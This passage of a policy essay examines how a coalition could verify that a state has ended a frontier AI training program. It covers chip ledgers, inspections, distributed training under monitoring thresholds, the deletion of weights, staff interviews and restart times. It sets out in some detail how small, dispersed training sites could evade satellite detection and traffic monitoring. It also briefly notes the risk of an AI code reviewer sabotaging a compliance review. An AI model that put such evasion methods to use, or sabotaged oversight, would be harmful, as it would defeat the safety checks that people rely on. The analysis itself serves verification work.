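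**Short-notice inspections.** Inspectors eventually have to look inside suspicious buildings. As a precedent, Rahman cites the agreement between the United States and Russia to allow 18 inspections of nuclear facilities a year. That many inspections would be useful only if inspectors already had a lead. If a country has 3,000 buildings that could each hold 1,000 chips, and only one does, 18 random inspections have a 0.6 percent chance of finding it. If sales records or a tip narrow the list to 30 buildings, the chance rises to 60 percent.

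Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier information, inspections and open sources as supplementary checks, less robust than their six main layers. That ranking seems right for small sites. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 40 H100s that could break MIRI's limit in two years would need 52 kilowatts. The 40,000 that could break Forethought's limit in that time would need 52 megawatts, and if they were all in one place, a site that large should be visible in satellite images.

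### Training spread over many small sites

The chips can be spread across separate sites. With the DiLoCo training method, each site sends the others only an occasional, compressed summary of how its copy of the model has changed, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a state or company could train this way. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The sites are linked at 100 megabits a second, and the training lasts about two years. The cheapest arrangements Rahman found were:

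| Total training | Sites | Cost of hardware | Training that would give an equally good model in one well-planned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The totals in the left-hand column are targets, and the two-site arrangement slightly exceeds its target. The targets allow for the computing lost by working at separate sites. Much of this loss comes from copies of the model drifting apart between exchanges, which gets worse as the number of sites grows. The last column also allows for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

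Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed limit. The published calculations don't go that far, because their largest run is 10^26 FLOP and Forethought's limit is 10^27. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the cost more than a hundredfold, so a run of 10^27 FLOP on sites this small looks impractical.

But a state trying to break Forethought's limit would have no reason to keep its sites that small. Eight sites with 5,000 H100s each would use about 6.5 megawatts per site, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years, ignoring any losses from splitting the work between them. Inspectors might miss all eight buildings, but a good ledger would show that 40,000 chips were missing.

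Nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way. The largest DiLoCo-type run in Rahman's survey, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Rahman's simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. Its results for thousands of sites are therefore quite uncertain, but the result for two sites, which matters most for MIRI's limit, needs much less extrapolation.

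Rahman also makes assumptions that favor a cheating state, such as an unlimited supply of good training data and sites that always finish their work at the same time. A state might want to finish in less than two years, since each month adds to the risk of discovery, but it would then need more sites. Rahman reports that networks like these could still exceed the limits in six months.

### Closing the gap in MIRI's draft

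MIRI's draft already forbids networks of sites that train a model together, however small each site is. These networks are hard to find, and it is hard to prove that a small cluster belongs to one. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI proposes changing the draft so that states must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow.

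The change targets older chips such as Nvidia's A100. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so they can train a larger model at each site. China's A100s are also hard to trace, because ChinaTalk is less sure of its figures for A100 sales than for Nvidia's later exports. MIRI's post estimates that the new rule would make a cheater use five times as many sites and nearly double the cost. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

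The rule would not affect the cheapest way to break MIRI's limit. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the two sites in Rahman's first arrangement would still be too small to register. MIRI could lower the threshold further, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more small users.

### How likely is a secret project to be found?

The published answers are mostly judgments, without a measured miss rate behind them. Rahman rates each countermeasure separately for states and for other cheats:

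| Countermeasure | Against a company or other private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

If a company hides a training run from a government that is closing its program, the government can use its police, tax records and courts to find it. If the government itself is cheating, none of the measures rates better than medium, but Rahman believes that a combination of them and ordinary intelligence work could expose a secret network.

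Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to find secret training sites because they can send so little data. In Rahman's scenarios, a site sends less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection (57 megabits a second). The traffic can also be intermittent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that the computers used to train a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a cheater could lengthen that interval.

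In its post, MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a distributed project secret. It assumes that the project would need tens of thousands of sites, that technicians would visit each one, and that some of those technicians would talk. This argument is good for a very large network but much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit MIRI itself proposes. Rahman calculates that such a run needs two sites and $1.6 million worth of hardware, and a few trusted people could operate those sites.

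The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a much larger secret project in Plan A, its proposal for managing the development of advanced AI. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group thinks others would very likely detect a project of that size. The project would have only 0.25 percent of the world's computing power, but it could reach Forethought's limit in about two months. If the world's stock of chips grows that much, even an error that small in the ledger could conceal a frontier training program.

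Secretly training a frontier model on ordinary computers is not feasible for now, because specialized chips are still so much better for training. By Plan A's estimate, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, training one model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organize in secret. Some skeptics think that any system for ruling out hidden training will eventually fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computers in general, but this overstates the current problem.

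*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten see a related problem in better algorithms, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A coalition would then have to lower its computing limit to cover these models, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

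## What should happen to the model weights, the records and the researchers?

Inspectors can verify that a chip has been destroyed by watching it go through a shredder, but they cannot verify that model weights are gone in the same way, because a state can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. The coalition needs the records and the researchers as evidence that the program has ended, but the state could also use them to restart it.

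### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also routinely produces many copies, because different groups of chips each hold the weights and developers save many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run would not rule out a hidden copy, because somebody might extract the weights by measuring physical side effects of the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outside thief. Somebody may also have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived.

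Cryptographers can prove the narrower claim that a particular device's memory has been erased, using the same principle as the memory wipes that Amodo Design tested. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method in which an inspector fills a small device's memory with random bits and the device sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it leaves no room for the old contents. The proof holds only if the inspector knows the size of the memory, nobody has altered the hardware, and no other machine stores the bits for the device.

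*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require cutting the device off from all outside help. The inspector asks for random blocks of the memory and times each answer, so that a distant accomplice can't reply fast enough. However, this method can't prove that all of the memory was erased. In an example from *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), 71 timed questions guarantee the erasure of 90 percent of a tiny memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. If the same share applied to H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the unverified tenths of 125 chips could together hold a 1-terabyte model.

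Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such erasure methods on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. The model would take up more than two million times as much. Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent data destruction, which has to prevent even a forensic laboratory from recovering the data.

The chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s have enough memory for 8,000 copies of a 1-terabyte model. Engineers may find a way to prove erasure at that scale, but the proof would cover only the devices that inspectors test, so inspectors could wipe every chip and still miss a copy of the model on a drive in a desk.

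It is much easier to prove that a state still has a model than to prove that it has deleted it. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how a company could regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it holds a file matching a registered fingerprint, without revealing the file. That proof needs only one copy, whereas a proof of deletion would have to cover every drive in the world.

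Publicly deleting the weights is weak evidence, because a cheating state with a spare copy loses nothing by doing it. Suppose 95 percent of honest states and 90 percent of cheating states would delete their weights in front of inspectors. Inspectors who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state was cheating would then lower their estimate only to 29 percent after watching the deletion.

### Delete the weights, seal them or keep using them?

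Deletion is still useful if the state is honest, since nobody can steal or revive a model that no longer exists. But the state loses the use of the model, and inspectors can no longer compare it with models that turn up later.

Under sealed custody, the state would keep the weights encrypted at a guarded site, with the key divided so that neither side could open them alone. Proofs of retention could show that the sealed file was still there, but an outside auditor would first have to confirm that it contained a real model. Custody would suit a company that has promised to keep its models, as Anthropic did in November 2025 for its released models. It would also let the state recover its models if the agreement collapsed, which might make the state more willing to sign but would let it restart the program sooner.

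Storing the weights with an international body would be risky. The IAEA could not keep Libya's bomb drawings because of what Kelley calls its "primitive sense of security". A vault containing several countries' best models would be an even more tempting target.

The state gives up the least under continued use, and the checks at known data centers would provide inspectors with new evidence every day. Like custody, though, continued use does not show whether a second copy exists.

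A hidden copy of a frontier model could run on only a few chips, although training the model might take 10,000 or 100,000, according to Barnett. Thirteen H100s can hold the weights of a 1-terabyte model in memory, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. The coalition should therefore plan as if a copy had survived. A surviving copy is tolerable if the model is safe enough for ordinary use. If the model could cause a catastrophe, or help somebody build one that could, Barnett would monitor the developer's inference and watch for weights leaving its sites, but concedes that even this may not be enough. A state that closes its program before training such a model has much less to prove.

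Most closing states would probably do best to keep a few approved models in monitored use, seal the others until inspectors no longer need them, and then erase the sealed ones. The erasure would be worth doing, but the coalition should give it little weight as proof.

### In what order should a program close?

None of the weapons programs closed in a good order. South Africa dismantled its bombs before the inspectors came, which in Kelley's view forced them to rely on "circumstantial secondary data", and Iraq destroyed most of its hidden weapons without recording it. The inspectors in Iraq then added to the problem, because they stopped tracking the remains of whatever they had destroyed, and the remains disappeared. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is "Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible." For an AI program, that suggests four steps:

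1. **Freeze.** The state stops all frontier training and blocks the deletion of files. Inspectors record the chips' serial numbers and seal the idle ones.
2. **Copy and commit.** The state copies its records and gives the coalition a hash of every file. It also hands over hashes of the weights and checkpoints, but makes no new copies of those.
3. **Analyze.** Inspectors compare the records with one another and with outside sources, question the staff, and follow up anomalies.
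4. **Destroy under observation.** The state destroys what both sides have agreed it should not keep, while inspectors watch and write down what they see.

The state has to hand over the hashes before it knows what the inspectors will ask, as with the traffic records at a data center. Scher and Thiergart cite a design for a cryptographic escrow that would let a state commit to a whole treaty declaration at the start and reveal it step by step. *A system overview* likewise recommends that developers commit all checkpoints to an independent body without revealing them.

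Waiting leaves the state with most of its program while the inspectors read the records. Kelley thinks the inspectors in Iraq were right to fear that they might have to leave before they had finished. If a coalition has the same fear, it could ship the chips abroad first, as the United States did with Libya's centrifuges. That would take the chips away from the state without destroying evidence. The servers' disks should stay sealed until somebody has copied their logs.

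The state and the coalition also have to agree on what counts as destroyed. In 1993 the IAEA team in South Africa defined a bomb part as destroyed if nobody could still measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognize its intended function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again.

The comparison with rebuilding is the most useful part of the definition for AI. Shredding a chip easily meets that standard, but deleting a model meets it only if no copy survives, because copying a file takes hours and training a frontier model takes months. Checkpoints matter too, because a state that deletes a finished model but keeps a checkpoint from nine tenths of the way through the run can restore the model with a tenth of the original computing.

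### Which records are worth keeping?

| Record | What it can help to confirm | Who outside the program may have a version |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | When each run took place, how many chips it used and how large it was | Usually nobody |
| Power bills | Whether a site used as much electricity as its logs imply | The power company |
| Purchase orders | How many chips, servers and drives the program bought | Sellers, banks and customs offices |
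| Code history | Which methods the program had, who wrote them and when work stopped | Sometimes a code-hosting company |
| Payroll | Who worked on the program and when they left | Banks and the tax office |

The records are most useful in combination, because power bills can expose a very large omission but inspectors would need the other records to find a smaller one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the final training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours and that DeepSeek-V3's took 2.788 million. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the Llama run would have used about 40,000 megawatt-hours and the DeepSeek run about 3,600. An unexplained tenth of the larger run's electricity bill could therefore hide a run on DeepSeek-V3's scale, which is several times MIRI's limit.

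Routine records can also help verify the declaration. Some of the best information on Iraq's nuclear program came from its safety department, whose reports on firefighting arrangements covered every site. An AI program's fire inspection reports, insurance policies and door-badge logs might likewise reveal a building missing from the declaration.

Laboratories could test the age of the paper and ink in South Africa's old operating logs, but anybody can create a computer file today and date it 2024. A hash lodged with an outsider in 2024 would solve this, because a file that matches it must have existed by then. States and companies that might later want to prove they have stopped should therefore start lodging hashes now. Scher suggests something similar, a signed ledger of a developer's code for later audits. Inspectors would still have to compare the logs with bills and testimony, because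 even an old log can be false.

How long the state should keep its records depends on what somebody could learn from them. Power bills, payroll and purchase orders contain no instructions for training a model, so the state can keep them for decades. Code and detailed training logs are closer to bomb drawings, and the state should eventually destroy them or lock them away. The IAEA allowed three months for South Africa's archive, which was too short for anyone who later wanted to check the agency's work. Inspectors should also keep their own notes. Kelley compares their task to managing a crime scene, where one of every three people only observes and documents.

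### How can inspectors read secret files?

A training log may reveal methods that a company spent years developing, and a data center's records may reveal military customers. The coalition also has reason to be cautious, because an inspector who reads the code could take the best ideas home and speed up another program. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

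States also have reason to fear that inspectors will spy. Kelley describes how UNSCOM let some missile inspectors use their visits to Iraq to plant sensing devices unrelated to their task. This damaged the commission's reputation "beyond repair". Some inspectors also showed secret aerial photographs to the Iraqis to speed up the process.

Hashes remove part of the conflict, since the state can keep its files at home and open only the ones inspectors select. Software could read many of the selected files and prove its findings cryptographically, much like the zero-knowledge proofs proposed for inference. For instance, a program could add up the chip-hours in a secret log and reveal only the total. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, suggests such methods for an AI treaty between the United States and China.

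Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and report only findings relevant to compliance. The inspectors would need to know that it had received the right code every time, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the review. Until such tools are reliable, a few vetted people will have to read the most sensitive files, as two weapons engineers did with Libya's drawings.

### What can the staff reveal?

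People who worked on the program know things that no record contains, such as whether a colleague took a drive home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms, is about checking a ban on research, but much of it also applies to a closed program. It covers four tasks:

- finding covert projects (8 mechanisms, such as whistleblowers, interviews and sting operations)
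- monitoring declared organizations (12, such as code review, resident auditors and recordkeeping)
- checking what declared chips are doing (5)
- keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading (3)

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for detecting covert projects. For declared organizations, he prefers automated code review and automated monitoring of inference. He also values reviewing any permitted training for unfamiliar methods, because a secret laboratory might want to use the large monitored clusters to scale up its discoveries. These rankings are informal judgments of benefits and drawbacks, and nobody has measured how often any of the mechanisms would detect a violation.

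**Whistleblowers.** Scher bases the proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement might produce no fines to share, so the coalition would have to fund the rewards. It could also offer asylum to informants and their families. A large secret program is far more likely to be reported than a small one. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that someone reports it that year is 95 percent with 300 staff and 10 percent with ten. Both figures would be lower if the government handpicked its staff.

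**Interviews.** The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This could defeat the purpose of the interview if the researcher fears that country's government, as did the Iraqi scientists who had dumped anthrax near a palace. A lawyer chosen by the researcher would be a better safeguard. Inspectors should question several people separately about small details, because a coached story usually covers only the main points. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

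**Signed statements.** At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way or planned. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They may be more useful inside a company, where an employee's refusal to sign would prompt inspectors to ask why.

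The government can help by ordering staff to report violations, including any that a superior told them to commit. CIA director James Schlesinger gave a similar order in 1973, telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order needs an amnesty for people who correct an old lie. Saddam's scientists still feared punishment for what they had already hidden, even after he ordered them to cooperate.

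Inspectors could also use the payroll to identify key researchers and track where they go. The Closing Window suggests interviewing them regularly about their work, and notes that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret program unnoticed because there are so few of them. One departure means little, but if 20 members of the same training team left for jobs that nobody would describe, inspectors should look into it. Tracking researchers gets harder if they move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

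Tracking people is also the most dangerous part of the scheme. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A government could put a critic on the list of "key researchers" and use the agreement to justify reading their messages. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk. Tracking should cover only people with rare and relevant skills and end after a fixed period, and the people tracked should be able to appeal to somebody outside their own government. These limits would also improve the evidence, since people who fear their government are less likely to talk to inspectors.

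### How long would a restart take?

A state that wants to resume frontier training needs chips, people and know-how. Existing weights are optional, but they save a lot of work. The state can restore these at the same time, so the slowest one sets the restart time. The figures below are invented to show how this works:

| What the state must restore | If it only sealed its program | If it closed its program thoroughly |
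|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 week, to break the seals and test the machines | 18 months, to buy and install new ones |
| People | No time, since they still work together | 6 months, to rehire them |
| Know-how | No time, since the code still exists | 9 months, to rewrite and test the code |
| Weights to build on | 1 day | 1 day, to download an open model |
| **Restart time** | **1 week** | **18 months** |

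The thorough closure looks safe as long as the inspectors are right about the chips. If the state has hidden enough of them, the restart time falls from 18 months to nine, the time needed to recover the know-how. A coalition should therefore also ask how long the second-slowest part of a restart would take, because it can still count on that delay if it is wrong about the slowest.

Obtaining model weights would never be the slow part of restarting a program, because a state could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. At 100 megabits a second, a 1-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to download. Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier, so deleting its own weights would set a leading state back only by those months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open-weight models to encryption software, which governments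 could not contain, and contrasts them with centrifuges. It concludes that governance should concentrate on hardware, which seems right, at least for restart time.

Know-how may be harder to recover than one would guess from a list of files. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building a bomb also takes skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" the bomb.

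The best evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Excellent physicists with Stalin's full support still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans. But some of the Soviet delay came from making plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the four years overstate the effect of missing skills. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that somebody willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

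Training a large model surely also takes unwritten skill, such as knowing which warning signs to ignore during a long training run. The need for that skill probably protects the coalition less than it would with bombs, because much of AI research exists as code that anybody with the right computers can run, and a beginner can learn from thousands of small experiments. A researcher who leaves at 30 may also remember the work for decades.

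Keeping the members of a training team apart may matter more than waiting for them to forget their skills. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes disarmament as taking apart a whole network of materials, skills and institutions. That network survives if a company moves its entire training team to inference work together.

A closed program could also keep inventing better methods with only a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that eight H100s were enough for about half of them. The estimate counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. Barnett also found that the compute used for new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so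 a limit of eight chips might block a larger share of future ones.

*On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives another reason to doubt that small laboratories can do much. It attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help most at large scale. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. But a small experiment may still produce an idea that works at large scale. By Barnett's figures, the original transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight old chips. One H100 could do that much in little more than a day. A small laboratory's main difficulty is finding out which of its ideas will work at scale, because testing them takes more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

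Better methods alone shorten the restart time. The lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* is that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a state could match a 10^27 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and would need only a twenty-seventh as many chips to do it in the same time. A worldwide halt that also restricted research would slow this progress. If a joint project kept working and publishing, the state that closed its program would benefit without employing any researchers. The coalition would have to recalculate the restart time every year.

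AI systems that can do AI research could eliminate the delay of rehiring people. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Once AI can do all of the research, a secret program will still need computing but no longer need human experts. In the invented example, a state with hidden chips and a model that could replace its researchers and rewrite its code might restart within weeks.

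This changes which models a state can safely keep after closing its program. A hospital's chatbot might also be able to do AI research, and the state could run thousands of copies. Scher suggests allowing only approved models on monitored chips, or scanning models' inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research. Neither method is robust yet, because developers can't reliably show what a model is unable to do, and users can disguise their requests. If a state insists on keeping a model that can do frontier research, the coalition should assume that the state has kept its researchers too, and estimate the restart time from the chips alone.

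## What evidence should satisfy a skeptical coalition, and when should it stop asking?

No inspection can completely rule out a secret program, so a coalition that insists on certainty will never stop asking for evidence. It has to decide how much doubt to accept, based on what it would lose by trusting a state that still has a program and what it would lose by suspecting one that has ended it.

Let *q* be the chance, after all the inspections, that a program is still running. Let *A* be the harm of accepting a closure that is false, and *R* the harm of refusing one that is genuine. Accepting then costs *qA* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *q*)*R*. Accepting is better when *qA* is the smaller amount, which gives a simple limit:

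**accept the closure if q < R / (A + R)**

If wrongly accepting the state's claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the coalition should accept when the probability that the program continues is below 50 percent. If wrongly accepting is nine times worse, the limit falls to 10 percent. The harm of wrongly rejecting the claim, *R*, is easy to underestimate. Besides lost trade, it includes the chance that a state that closed its program honestly and got nothing for it will start training again, and that other states will see this and decide not to close theirs.

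### Two members, one file

Suppose the inspections leave an 8 percent chance of a secret program, and every member agrees on that figure. One member is the closing state's military rival. Another is a distant trading partner with much less to fear. The harms below are invented:

| | Rival | Trading partner |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of wrongly accepting (*A*) | 50 | 10 |
| Harm of wrongly refusing (*R*) | 2 | 2 |
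| Highest chance of a secret program it should accept | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Average harm if it accepts at 8% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Average harm if it refuses at 8% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Better choice | Refuse | Accept |

Neither member has misread the evidence, so reviewing it together again won't resolve their disagreement. Whose limit applies then depends on the voting rules. Under Forethought's draft, no group of members can reach two thirds of the votes without the United States, so in practice the coalition can't be less demanding than the US government.

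The coalition can also lower the stakes instead of seeking more evidence. If monitoring after acceptance would catch a secret program early enough to prevent 60 percent of the harm, the rival's *A* falls from 50 to 20 and its limit rises to 9.1 percent. The rival could then accept the same file.

Some members will believe that a secret program could end in a catastrophe far worse than any loss of trade. If *A* is a million and *R* is 2, the limit is about two in a million, which no inspection could reach. A member that thinks this way should say so before the closing state gives anything up. It should also check its *R*, because an honest state that it turns away may resume training and create the same danger.

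### When another search is pointless

Asking for more evidence delays an honest state's reward and exposes more of its secrets. A request is worth making only if some possible answer would change the decision. The next table follows the rival from 8 percent through a series of independent searches, each with a miss rate of 0.2 and a 95 percent chance that an honest state passes:

| Extra search | Chance of a secret program beforehand | After a clean result | After an anomaly | Average harm avoided by searching |
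|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 1.8% | 58% | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4% | 23% | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.4% | 0.08% | 6% | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1.3% | 0 |

The first search reduces the average harm from 1.84 to 0.89 because the rival, which would otherwise refuse, can accept after a clean result and refuse only after an anomaly. By the fourth search, even an anomaly would leave the chance that the program continues at 1.3 percent, well under the rival's limit of 3.8 percent. The rival would accept whatever the inspectors found, so it should not ask for that search. It should probably skip the third as well, unless searching costs almost nothing.

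A search can also be pointless because it is too weak. If the inspectors only repeat their earlier work, and have a 90 percent chance of again missing any program they missed the first time, a clean result lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that a program still exists only from 8 percent to 7.6. The rival would refuse at either figure. Iraq's offer to measure the anthrax it had poured away was too weak in the same way, because no measurement could have established how much there had been. A member in this position should name a different kind of evidence that would satisfy it, or admit that it means to refuse.

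### Syria, the file that stayed open

Iraq is the clearest case of a coalition refusing to close a file on weapons that no longer existed. Syria is the best case for studying the opposite mistake, closing a file while weapons remain, although the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, never quite made that mistake.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026). Its record on what it declared looks excellent. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. A coalition that cared only whether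 the declaration was correct, and not whether it was complete, would have closed the case.

OPCW inspectors kept Syria's chemical weapons file open because Syria repeatedly changed its declaration. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts 20 amendments by October 2024, in which Syria admitted to things it had left out. The OPCW raised 26 issues from 2014 onward and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Some of the other 19 concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

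Syria soon confirmed the doubts by attacking civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A chlorine attack followed in Douma in 2018. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had and settle every open issue. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights. Keeping the file open was right, but it didn't prevent the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A coalition that refuses to accept a state's claim to have closed its program still needs a plan for stopping the program.

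The evidence finally came after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, when the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites and talk to former weapons experts. The OPCW had information on more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 and judged that at least four might have belonged in the declaration. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

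Even with a willing government, the account may never be complete. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Flatoff reports that Israel bombed chemical weapons stockpiles after Assad's fall, and that the inspectors had to leave temporarily in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. In May 2026 Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that there would ever be "a 100-percent accurate declaration". Records may still fill some of the gaps. Jeles (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, that Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents by October.

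The OPCW's members handled this sensibly. Their 2021 decision would have restored Syria's rights only after it settled every issue. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council decide instead, "taking into account any progress made". Syria hadn't completed any of the required measures by May 2026, but it got its voting rights back in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Inspections continued, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

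A coalition on AI could likewise reward a state for cooperating before the coalition ends its inquiry. The state may then lose interest in cooperating, as Libya did after sanctions ended. Syria's new rulers also had an unusual reason to be open, since they were revealing the secrets of an enemy, while a government that closes its own AI program would have to reveal its own secrets.

### Rules that might prevent both mistakes

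Iraq did not get a usable list of what it still had to do until two weeks before the invasion. Setting closure criteria in advance would avoid that, but there are few precedents. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies when it ends entirely. Finke asks when a worldwide limit on AI could be relaxed, rather than when to stop investigating one state, but the proposed tests also apply here. A good condition should track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and have worked before.

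Criteria that track the risk closely are usually harder to verify. The coalition can easily check that inspectors have counted every declared chip, but that count reveals little about hidden chips. It wants to know whether a secret program exists, but nobody can verify that none does. Usable criteria fall between these two, such as a maximum number of missing chips of a given speed, a maximum probability that inspectors miss a site of a given size, and a minimum time the state would need to restart the program.

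The objection to fixing the standard in advance is that a cheating state will prepare for the test. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work toward meeting a condition whatever its purpose was. If the coalition closed the case after five years without a detected violation, for instance, a state could pass by leaving its hidden chips switched off for five years. The coalition could keep part of the test unpredictable by setting the standard in advance but leaving open which places inspectors will visit. For the worldwide limit, Finke recommends letting a new organization work out the conditions during a fixed initial period. That seems worse for a single state closing its program, because the state would have to give up the program before learning what would count as proof.

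Under **a limit on reopening**, the coalition could reopen a settled issue only with evidence that the inspectors did not have when they settled it. This would protect the state from having to answer the same question every year, as Iraq had to. One of Kelley's general lessons is that other states may not accept even a successful disarmament.

But new information can change what old evidence means. When Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, UNSCOM had to recheck findings that had seemed settled. The rule should therefore also allow a case to be reopened when someone shows that an earlier finding relied on a false statement. Members will still argue over what counts as new, so it may help to make starting an inquiry easier than imposing penalties. If an inquiry required a third of the votes and withdrawing benefits required two thirds, the United States, with 52 percent of the votes in Forethought's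 scheme, could start an inquiry alone but could not withdraw benefits alone. The other members together could start an inquiry without it.

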